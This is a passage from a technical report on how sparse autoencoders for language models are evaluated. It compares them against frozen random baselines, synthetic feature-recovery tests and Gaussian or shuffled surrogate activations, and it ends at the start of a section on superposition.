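| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent writes | Encoder directions, offsets and thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The whole encoder, and the decoder within that limit |
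| Frozen encoder | The direction used to detect each latent | Decoder directions, offsets and thresholds |

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that none of these baselines removes all learning. An SAE with a frozen decoder must build every activation out of random directions, but its encoder can learn which ones to combine. The dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so the encoder has many possible combinations. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to select from this large random dictionary.

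With a frozen encoder, by contrast, each latent fires on tokens at the far end of a random direction. Because 160 of 73,728 latents are active on each token, the average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. These tokens often have something in common, as the strongest examples along random directions in BERT did. Training can then set the latent's decoder direction to whatever best reconstructs them.

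The random directions are either isotropic, meaning equally likely to point anywhere, or drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. The covariance-matched directions depend on the data, since they tend to point where the activations vary a lot. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they raise the explained variance of a frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57. The main results use them for the frozen decoder and isotropic directions for the other two baselines, because those choices worked best.

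The researchers trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each. They used two main designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number on each token.

### Results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Apart from auto-interpretability, they are averages over three random seeds.

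| SAE | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | shown only in a chart | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

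The abstract gives the comparison as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each figure uses the best baseline for that measure, which is the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and causal editing, and the frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline does this well on all three. The soft-frozen decoder is 0.06 behind in probing with one latent, and the frozen decoder is 0.17 behind in causal editing.

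The auto-interpretability scores come from 200 randomly chosen latents. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest passages, then judged whether each of 100 new passages would activate it. Half of the new passages did activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

The soft-frozen decoder's auto-interpretability score of 0.88 is less surprising given that the score depends only on when a latent is active, and this baseline's encoder can learn freely.

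The frozen encoder is the better control for this measure, and it does much worse than the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7, while at least two thirds of the fully trained SAE's latents must score 0.7 or more to give its mean of 0.90. Some of the frozen encoder's latents are still clear. Korznikov and colleagues describe baseline latents for measurements and quantities, and for words expressing kindness, though they chose these examples from the highest-scoring latents.

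The SAEs also differ in reconstruction quality. The fully trained SAE leaves 14.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21.5% for the soft-frozen decoder, 43% for the frozen decoder, and more than half for the frozen encoder.

### Measuring the gaps from chance

The probing gap of 0.69 against 0.72 looks small partly because the scale starts at 0.5, the accuracy of a random guess. A fairer comparison is the share of the trained SAE's advantage over chance that the baseline keeps:

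$$\frac{0.692 - 0.5}{0.721 - 0.5} = \frac{0.192}{0.221} \approx 87\% .$$

By the same calculation, the soft-frozen decoder keeps 72% and the frozen encoder 62%. Across both designs and all three layers, the best baseline keeps between 75% and 99%. Random directions therefore account for most of the one-latent probing score, but in some settings learning adds much more than is apparent from the raw figures.

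Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' success to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will align with any given concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. The trained SAE leads more consistently when the probe can use five latents, but the best baseline still achieves between 82% and 93% of the SAE's advantage over chance.

RAVEL scores, which measure causal editing, need a similar correction. An edit with no effect would score about 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for preserving the others, or about 0.5 overall. In layer 12, the frozen decoder keeps only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline, the frozen encoder keeps 64%, and the soft-frozen decoder keeps all of it.

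In the other two layers, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scores between 0.48 and 0.54. The baselines match the trained SAEs there only because hardly any of the edits work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise treats layer 12 as the only informative layer for this test.

These results are consistent with how each test uses the dictionary. Random decoder directions have little effect on probing, which reads only the latents' activations, but they make editing much worse because editing writes those directions back into the model.

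### Significance tests

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the fully trained SAEs were better than the baselines, using one-sided Welch t-tests on three seeds of each. Each measure had 30 comparisons, covering five frozen variants, two SAE designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. The difference was not significant in 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, or 32%, somewhat more than the "roughly a quarter" given in the paper.

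The soft-frozen decoder accounts for most of these ties:

| Baseline | Probing: trained SAE significantly better | Editing: trained SAE significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Frozen decoder or frozen encoder | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The trained SAE was usually measurably better than SAEs with a completely frozen encoder or decoder. One of these comparisons is unfair, though, because the JumpReLU SAE for Llama with a covariance-matched frozen decoder evidently failed to train. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 in probing, but it still adds one significant result to each column.

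Three seeds give little statistical power, so two SAEs that tie may still differ in quality. For the headline probing comparison, the reported means and standard deviations imply a gap of 0.029 with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice the observed one. The paper reports no statistical tests for probing with five latents, but in layer 12 every baseline scores more than three standard errors below the trained SAE.

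### How far a soft-frozen decoder can turn

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to a fully trained SAE, so the argument depends on how random its directions really are. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a decoder is very unlikely to align with real features. Let $y$ be the direction of a feature and $d_0$ a random start in $n$ dimensions. The chance that their cosine is at least $\tau$ is at most $e^{-n\tau^2/2}$. With $m$ latents, the chance that any start is that close to $y$ is therefore at most

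$$m\, e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.64 / 2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316} .$$

This shows that no decoder vector can point exactly along a given feature, but it doesn't rule out substantial partial alignment. The calculation that follows is original to this report.

Let $u$ be any unit vector at right angles to $d_0$, and consider

$$d = \tau\, d_0 + \sqrt{1 - \tau^2}\; u .$$

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of $\tau$ with its initial direction, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with $u$ is $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, which for $\tau = 0.8$ is $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$. A soft-frozen decoder vector can therefore rotate by 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction orthogonal to its initial direction. The cosine between two random directions in this space has a standard deviation of only 0.02.

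Starting from the random direction closest to a feature helps a little more. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and rotating it toward the feature as far as the limit allows raises the cosine to 0.67. The researchers required 0.8 for a match in their experiment with known features, so the soft-frozen decoder would still fail by that standard.

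Several latents together can do better. Suppose $k$ of them are equally active, and each has turned as far as it can toward the same feature from an independent random start. Their contributions along the feature add up to $0.6k$, while the leftover random parts partly cancel and have a combined length of about $0.8\sqrt{k}$. The cosine between their sum and the feature is then

$$\frac{0.6k}{\sqrt{(0.6k)^2 + 0.64k}} ,$$

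which is 0.86 for five latents. With 160 latents active per token, an SAE has room for groups of this kind, although nobody has checked whether soft-frozen SAEs form them.

The researchers also tried stricter limits on the same BatchTopK SAE. The table adds the largest possible cosine with an orthogonal direction, along with the results for a completely frozen decoder that also started from isotropic directions:

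| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with an orthogonal direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues note that probing and editing scores barely change between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, while explained variance falls. They conclude that probing and editing scores are insensitive to whether an SAE has learned meaningful directions. The differences in these scores are about the size of the variation between seeds.

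Causal editing, however, seems to need some learning in the decoder, though a modest rotation is enough. Even the strictest limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a learned direction, about 15 times the typical value for random directions. Removing this remaining freedom, as in the last row, lowers the editing score by 0.12 and explained variance by 0.26. Both drops are larger than those caused by tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95. Probing shows no such drop, as expected, because it doesn't use the decoder.

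### Do SAEs stay near their random start?

Korznikov and colleagues used the soft-frozen decoder to test the hypothesis that ordinary SAEs also barely move from their starting directions. They call this "lazy training", a term from research on neural networks that fit their data through very small changes to their initial weights. If SAEs train this way, their decoder directions stay mostly random even without a constraint, and good reconstruction comes from many small adjustments.

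The direct evidence comes from the early training of one JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder vectors were still close to where they started. Results were similar after 10%, when explained variance was 0.82. For that point, the paper reports cosines between the current and initial vectors near 0.8 in its text but near 1.0 in the chart caption. The discrepancy matters because a cosine of 0.8, unlike one near 1.0, allows a large learned component. The measurements also cover only the first 10% of training.

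Yang (2026) reports in *Feature Lottery?* that, in an SAE with 2,048 latents for Pythia-160M, matched decoder directions at the random start and at convergence had a cosine of 0.895. This supports the hypothesis for a small dictionary, but the latents' activity changed far more than their decoder directions. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.895 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.45 with a learned direction.

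Yang also tracked how consistently each latent responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. Very early in training, a latent's consistency was almost uncorrelated with its final consistency (rank correlation about 0.03). After 5% of the steps, the correlation had risen to 0.41. The most consistent tenth of latents at that stage ended with an average consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least consistent tenth. Much of what a latent responds to therefore takes shape during the same early period when decoder directions seem to move little, so an encoder can learn a great deal while the decoder stays near its start.

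Comparisons between seeds are evidence against the hypothesis in other SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the average GPT-2 latent recurred in about 75% of other runs at a cosine of at least 0.7. Independent random starts cannot produce this agreement. Suppose two latents from different runs each have a cosine of $c$ with the same learned direction and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then $c^2$. For this to reach 0.7, $c$ must be at least 0.84, so each latent's cosine with a start orthogonal to the learned direction is at most $\sqrt{1-0.7} \approx 0.55$. Under the soft-frozen limit, $c$ would be about 0.6, and the cosine between the two latents would be only 0.36.

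Most latents in those GPT-2 SAEs must therefore have moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit. Removing the latents that recurred in almost every run damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many of the latents that almost never recurred. Transcoders vary more, and in some of those that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, most latents did not recur in a second run.

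The amount of training may explain part of the conflict. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares agreement between seeds with the agreement expected of random dictionaries. After short training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions across seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised that similarity. An SAE may quickly learn to reconstruct activations from nearly random directions and only later move them toward directions that recur across seeds. Testing this would require measuring the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its initial value throughout training, for dictionaries of several sizes.

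### Other tests with random dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) got less favorable results for frozen decoders in an earlier study, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. They tried to change one attribute of a sentence, such as the recipient's name, by editing a few latents. For each sentence, they searched for up to two, four or six latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to that of the changed sentence. They then checked whether the model made the same prediction as when they substituted the changed sentence's activation directly.

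SAEs trained on these sentences did much better at this than versions with decoders frozen at their random start, so the test detects learned directions that some of Korznikov and colleagues' measures miss. But Makelov and colleagues also tested SAEs trained on ordinary web text, and these did no better than the frozen ones. Edits to the web-text SAEs often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the frozen SAEs' encoders were trained on the task's own sentences and the web-text SAEs were not. The result is still relevant to most published SAEs, which are trained on web text.

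A random encoder does badly at matching related terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents, with more weight on rare ones, to find corresponding terms in different biomedical vocabularies. The control is a random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one, which did worse than the model's plain activations. Learned encoder directions clearly help here, although matching terms well doesn't show that each latent represents one feature.

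Replacing part of an SAE with random weights after training is a different test, because the remaining parts cannot adapt. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on the model's output exceeds a fixed threshold. A trained SAE had 328 such latents. Replacing its decoder with a random one lowered the count to 225, and replacing its encoder with a random one raised it to 3,040. The count rose because the random encoder activated nearly every latent in the dictionary, so a large count can mean that the SAE has lost its sparsity. A frozen encoder with a controlled L0 avoids this problem.

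Korznikov and colleagues also compared published SAEs for the image model CLIP with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. They inspected the images that activated latents which rarely fire. Some trained latents were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. They did not score these latents, so the comparison is only illustrative.

The abstract of the paper's November 2026 version ends by saying that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, makes the weaker claim that Korznikov and colleagues found current measures insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The frozen baselines better support this weaker claim. They show how high some scores can be without freely learned directions, but they cannot show that a fully trained SAE's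 directions are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap for each measure separately. They have not run the baselines on transcoders. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results comparing a new SAE design with all three baselines.

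## Testing recovery on synthetic and shuffled activations

Nobody knows what a model's true features are, so frozen baselines cannot show whether a fully trained SAE has found them. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from known features and check whether the SAE recovers those features. They can also remove some of the structure from real activations and see what latents the SAE produces when there is little left to find.

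### Measuring recovery

Suppose the data contain $G$ features with directions $f_1, \dots, f_G$, and the SAE has decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$. The usual measure of how well the SAE has recovered feature $i$ is its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction:

$$r_i = \max_j \cos(f_i,\, d_j) .$$

Researchers report either the average of $r_i$ over all features, called mean max cosine similarity, or the share of features for which $r_i$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Even a random dictionary has a mean max cosine similarity above zero. For example, among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it.

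The average also lets one latent count as the match for several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a large artificial test for SAEs, prevent this by pairing each latent with at most one feature. They choose the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible and report

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, G)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\cos(f_i,\, d_j)| .$$

Both measures assess only directions. An SAE could have the right decoder directions and still activate them on the wrong inputs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use the F1 score to measure how well each latent's activity detects its closest feature.

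Some errors of this second kind are unavoidable for an ordinary SAE encoder, which applies one matrix and then a fixed nonlinear function. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot always compute the correct feature strengths, even when a slower method could. In the earlier example with three features at 120 degrees, doubling the readings would correct the half-strength values when two features are active, but would give twice the correct value when only one is.

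### An early success on easy data

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested recovery on synthetic activations in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated 256-dimensional activations from 512 features, each a random direction, with about five active at a time. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together.

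A plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost completely when the penalty was in the right range, which spanned nearly a factor of ten. It still worked with a dictionary up to eight times too large. When the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly, so low reconstruction error did not guarantee recovery even in this easy setting.

The researchers then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a small language model. Since they no longer knew the true features, they compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another, reasoning that two correct dictionaries should agree. The dictionaries agreed on the artificial data, but agreement was much lower on the language model's activations.

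Conjecture's researchers found no dead latents in even their largest dictionaries, and took this as very weak evidence that a model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features. One of them later regretted publishing that number and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained long enough.

### A harder test with 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues made the task much harder by drawing 3,200 random feature directions in only 100 dimensions, an expansion factor of 32, with an average of 20 features active in each sample. In one version, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities had a long tail, from about one sample in 16 down to one in 316,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

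The researchers tested top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct its input both with its full dictionary and with only the first part of that dictionary. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with its closest latent was above 0.8.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
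| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When features occurred with equal frequency, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance, which a researcher working with real activations might have found acceptable. In the long-tailed version, all four designs explained about 71%.

Top-k's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency data contain enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that top-k's strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but the number of truly active features varied between samples, typically by four or five, so one might have expected a flexible limit to help.

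When feature frequencies were long-tailed, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, but those account for much of the activity. The most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% produce almost 99%. An SAE that finds only the frequent features would miss most of the features but could still describe much of what is active on a typical sample. The rarest features give an SAE very few examples to learn from.

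Top-k did not stand out on real activations. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, frozen versions of a top-k SAE were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that top-k's good recovery is an artifact of the synthetic data. That doesn't quite follow, because the scores they used on Gemma do not measure recovery. Top-k might find more true features there without scoring higher.

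### How crowded the artificial data are

Korznikov and colleagues also argue that, since three designs fail on such simple data, a more realistic test could only be harder. One way to check this is a rule from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from a small number of measurements. As O'Neill and colleagues explain, recovering $k$ active features out of $m$ from $n$ dimensions requires $n$ to exceed some constant times $k \ln(m/k)$. A lower value of

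$$\frac{n}{k \ln(m/k)}$$

therefore means a more crowded space. The rule doesn't give an exact cutoff, and it assumes that the dictionary is already known, whereas an SAE must learn it. But it does allow a comparison:

| Setting | Dimensions $n$ | Features or latents $m$ | Active $k$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, artificial data | 256 | 512 | 5 | 11 |
| *Sparse Transformer* | 256 | 8,192 | 8 | 4.6 |
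| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, artificial data | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 3.7 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, SAE for Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 2.3 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, artificial data | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 1.0 |

A simple calculation illustrates the difference between the last two rows. Suppose an SAE already had every true direction, all features had strength 1, and the encoder kept the $k$ latents with the largest dot products. Each dot product would include random interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is 0.45 on the artificial data and 0.26 in the Gemma setting. The encoder would choose about 7 of the 20 correct latents on the artificial data and about 115 of the 160 in the Gemma setting.

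The artificial data are probably harder in this respect than real activations. The comparison is uncertain because the Gemma row uses the SAE's size and sparsity, which the researchers chose, and Gemma's own values for these are unknown. At the other sparsity levels Korznikov and colleagues tried on Gemma, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 4.2, always above the ratio for the artificial data.

In other respects the synthetic data are too easy, because their features are independent, whereas concepts in language often occur together or include one another. A low recovery rate on these data is strong evidence that explained variance does not measure recovery, but we can't infer much from it about how many features an SAE recovers from Gemma.

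### Correlated and nested features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built less crowded data with more realistic relations between features. They arranged 10,880 of their 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature can be active only when the feature above it in the tree is active, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Two features directly below the same feature are never active together. Other correlations link features across the data. The rarest features have a base probability of one in 2,000, far higher than that of the rarest features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

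Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that real SAEs also have too few latents. They trained five SAE designs on 200 million samples each. Chanin later used the same data to check whether SAE benchmarks track recovery.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained more information about the features than any SAE extracted without labels.

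Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, which lets them reconstruct the activations more closely. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their F1 and MCC fell. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between feature directions to improve the reconstruction.

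O'Neill and colleagues found that more powerful encoders could infer feature strengths more accurately, but an encoder that finds better combinations of latents can also succeed with the wrong dictionary.

Correlations between features also push an SAE toward wrong directions. Suppose two features at right angles are both active with strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activity of 2. One latent along their sum would need an activity of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and would count once toward L0, so a penalty on activity favors the combination whenever the dictionary has room for it. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs learned such combinations instead of the true features at every learning rate and sparsity penalty tested. The problem largely remained even when 75% of the training samples contained only one true feature.

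A latent for "red triangle" can be clear to a human rater even if the network represents "red" and "triangle" separately. A dictionary can therefore be interpretable without containing the network's features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the assumption that features are directions. Their data show that SAEs can fail when that assumption is true, but cannot show that the assumption is true of language models. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or level of correlation to simulate.

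### A language model with known vectors

The model in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) is closer to a real network, and its MLP outputs are sums of known vectors. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, eight of which are active on each token. In a test on 100 neurons, descriptions predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Most of these known units therefore also seem to have clear meanings.

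The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder for the third layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active per token:

| Method | Mean max cosine with the true vectors | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |

Random directions would score about 0.23, so the SAE found something, but most of its latents cannot be close copies of the true vectors.

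The SAE should have had the easier task because, unlike the transcoder, it received the output it had to reconstruct, and the true vectors would have given it a perfect solution. Its match remained poor when the researchers changed the sparsity or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka designs, with scores between 0.365 and 0.469. The transcoder always scored at least 1.5 times as high.

Crowding is not a good explanation either, since the ratio of 4.6 is higher than in any of the Gemma settings. The researchers suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with convenient directions that have no role in the computation, while a transcoder must also get the inputs right. Neurons that often activate together may contribute, because they would favor combined latents, but the researchers do not test this separately.

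The researchers also trained a smaller, ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse MLP. A typical neuron in the copy drew 80% of its associations from about 150 of the original neurons. One such neuron combined original neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", for words after "together", and for expressions of time. Compressing many sparse units into fewer neurons can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, but this does not show that neurons in ordinary language models became polysemantic the same way.

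### Three ways to remove structure

For the opposite test, a researcher starts with real activations, arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and makes a surrogate that keeps only some of their properties:

| Surrogate | Method | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted coordinates | Shuffle each column separately | The exact distribution of every coordinate | Correlations and all other relations between coordinates |
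| Matched Gaussian | Draw new rows from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | Means, variances, correlations and PCA directions | Heavy tails, clusters and sparse features |
| Permuted rows | Shuffle whole rows and leave the text in place | The complete set of activation vectors | The link between activations and text |

Suppose two coordinates are both 1 on the same 10% of tokens and both 0 on the rest. A single feature along the diagonal accounts for both. If each coordinate is shuffled independently across tokens, both are 1 on only about 1% of tokens, and exactly one is 1 on about 18%. The best description now has two features, one along each axis. In a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, every point still lies on the diagonal, but positions along it are normally distributed and 37% are negative. Shuffling whole activation vectors leaves the points unchanged but assigns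 them to random tokens.

As the example shows, data with permuted coordinates can still contain features. Permuting makes the coordinates independent, so any sparse coordinate becomes a real feature that an SAE or ICA can find. This matters most for MLP neurons, which can have heavy-tailed activity. Randomly rotating the activations first makes each coordinate close to Gaussian, as Liu and Han found for random directions, so the shuffled data will be nearly Gaussian too.

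Permuting the rows does not affect SAE training, which already takes activations in random order. It instead tests the auto-interpretability score, which should fall to chance. A higher score would mean that answers can be guessed from other cues, such as the number of marked tokens. In the closest published control, Paulo and colleagues swapped descriptions between latents. That control preserves the patterns in each latent's activity, so it does not show whether an explainer invents convincing themes for random examples.

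The first two surrogates also break the link with text, so they are useful for testing measures that do not involve descriptions, such as explained variance, sparsity and agreement between seeds.

### Why whitened Gaussian data have no preferred directions

Whitening removes the last structure from the Gaussian surrogate, its unequal variances. The result $z$ has the density

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\, e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2/2} ,$$

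which depends only on the length of $z$. A rotation $Q$ does not change lengths, so $Qz$ has the same distribution as $z$. Along every direction, the activity has a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 0, which leaves PCA and ICA nothing to find.

The same is true for an SAE. Take any SAE with encoder matrix $W$ and decoder matrix $D$, and rotate both to get $WQ^{\top}$ and $QD$, along with the offsets that are vectors in activation space. On the input $Qz$, the rotated SAE computes the same latent activities as the original does on $z$, because $WQ^{\top}Qz = Wz$. Its reconstruction is the original one rotated by $Q$, so the error has the same length. Since $Qz$ and $z$ have the same distribution, the expected loss satisfies

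$$\mathcal{L}(WQ^{\top},\, QD) = \mathcal{L}(W,\, D)$$

for every rotation $Q$. If one dictionary is optimal, so is every rotated version of it. Training may still favor certain angles between latents, such as an even spread, but the orientation of the whole dictionary must come from the random start. Two SAEs trained from different seeds should therefore agree no more than chance allows.

One practical exception is that training with the Adam optimizer can depend on the choice of axes even when the loss does not, because Adam adjusts each coordinate separately (Xiao and Wilson, 2026, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*).

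Without whitening, the Gaussian surrogate keeps the PCA directions, which can dominate the results. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single principal component holds up to 99.9% of the variance in some models. They describe a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. An SAE could explain a similarly high share of the total variance on Gaussian data with the same covariance, so Delisle and Tan remove the component before training and add it back to the reconstruction.

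Whitening real activations can itself affect how well SAEs recover features. Xiao and Wilson generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, then scaled some dimensions up to 100 times as much as others. This was a fixed rescaling, not whitening, but it changed the relative size of errors in a similar way. SAEs had a recovery score of 0.836 when trained in the original space and about 0.50 when trained on the rescaled data. With so few dimensions, random directions would probably score close to 0.50 too. If nobody knows the scale at which a model's features are sparse, whitening could reveal or hide them. A fair comparison would therefore train SAEs on real and surrogate data with the same scaling.

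### SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogates

Very few researchers have run these tests. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on simple Gaussian data to compare with artificial features and word vectors. As a noise control, they also fed Gaussian token embeddings through a trained model. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained SAEs on covariance-matched Gaussian versions of a language model's activations, or scored latents after permuting coordinates or rows.

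Existing shuffle tests usually alter the SAE instead of the data. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), for example, keeps the strengths of the active latents on each token but assigns them to other latents. This makes reconstruction worse, as expected, but the paper notes that the same could happen with a dictionary that has no interpretable latents.

The closest experiment to the Gaussian test uses image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on activations from two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and on Gaussian data with the same covariance. The training recipe was the same for both:

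| Layer and training data | Variance left unexplained | Latents active per token |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP layer 11, real | 9.6% | 223 |
| SigLIP layer 11, Gaussian | 10.6% | 819 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, real | 4.5% | 76 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, Gaussian | 7.4% | 376 |

For SigLIP, explained variance alone barely distinguishes real activations from Gaussian data, but the Gaussian data needed four to five times as many active latents. The real activations must therefore have structure beyond their covariance. This structure need not consist of separate features, because heavy-tailed activity alone can make data easier to describe with a few latents.

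Li also tested whether latents from two SAEs have the same effect on the model's output. Li paired each latent with a similar one from the other SAE using the one-to-one matching described above, then removed each latent's contribution in turn and compared the changes in output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

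When both SAEs were trained on real activations with different seeds, 41% of pairs passed for SigLIP and 70% for DINOv2. When one SAE was trained on real activations and the other on Gaussian data, none of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP and one of 2,560 passed for DINOv2. So the covariance and the training method are not enough to produce the latents that recur across seeds in these layers. Li did not compare Gaussian-trained SAEs with one another, which would have tested the prediction that their orientation comes mainly from the random start and the covariance.

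Li also made copies of the trained SAEs that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder directions to other latents. Each latent had a cosine of 1 with its match, yet none of the 640 pairs passed. Latents can therefore score perfectly on recovered directions while being active on entirely the wrong inputs.

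## Whether interpretable latents in excess of dimensions show superposition

An SAE can produce tens of thousands of latents with clear descriptions from activations that have only a few thousand dimensions. To conclude that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, a researcher needs four premises, and interpretability scores bear on only one of them:

| Premise | Control | Result that would refute it |
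|---|---|---|
| The latents are clearer than a baseline | Neurons, ICA directions, randomized transformers and frozen SAEs, all rated the same way | The baselines get equally good ratings |
| More of them are distinct than there are dimensions | A count that leaves out duplicates, opposites and combinations | The remaining latents do not outnumber the dimensions |
| They belong to the model, not to the dictionary's size or settings | New random seeds, other dictionary sizes, other values of L0 | Different settings give different latents |
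| The model uses them | Interventions, compared with equally large changes in other directions | The effects are no larger or more specific than in the comparison |

The evidence that latents are interpretable is mixed. They keep their meaning over a wider range of activation levels than MLP neurons do, but SAEs trained on randomized transformers often get automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones. Even if every latent had a perfect score, the inference to superposition could still fail if one of its other premises were false.

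### When a rotation is enough

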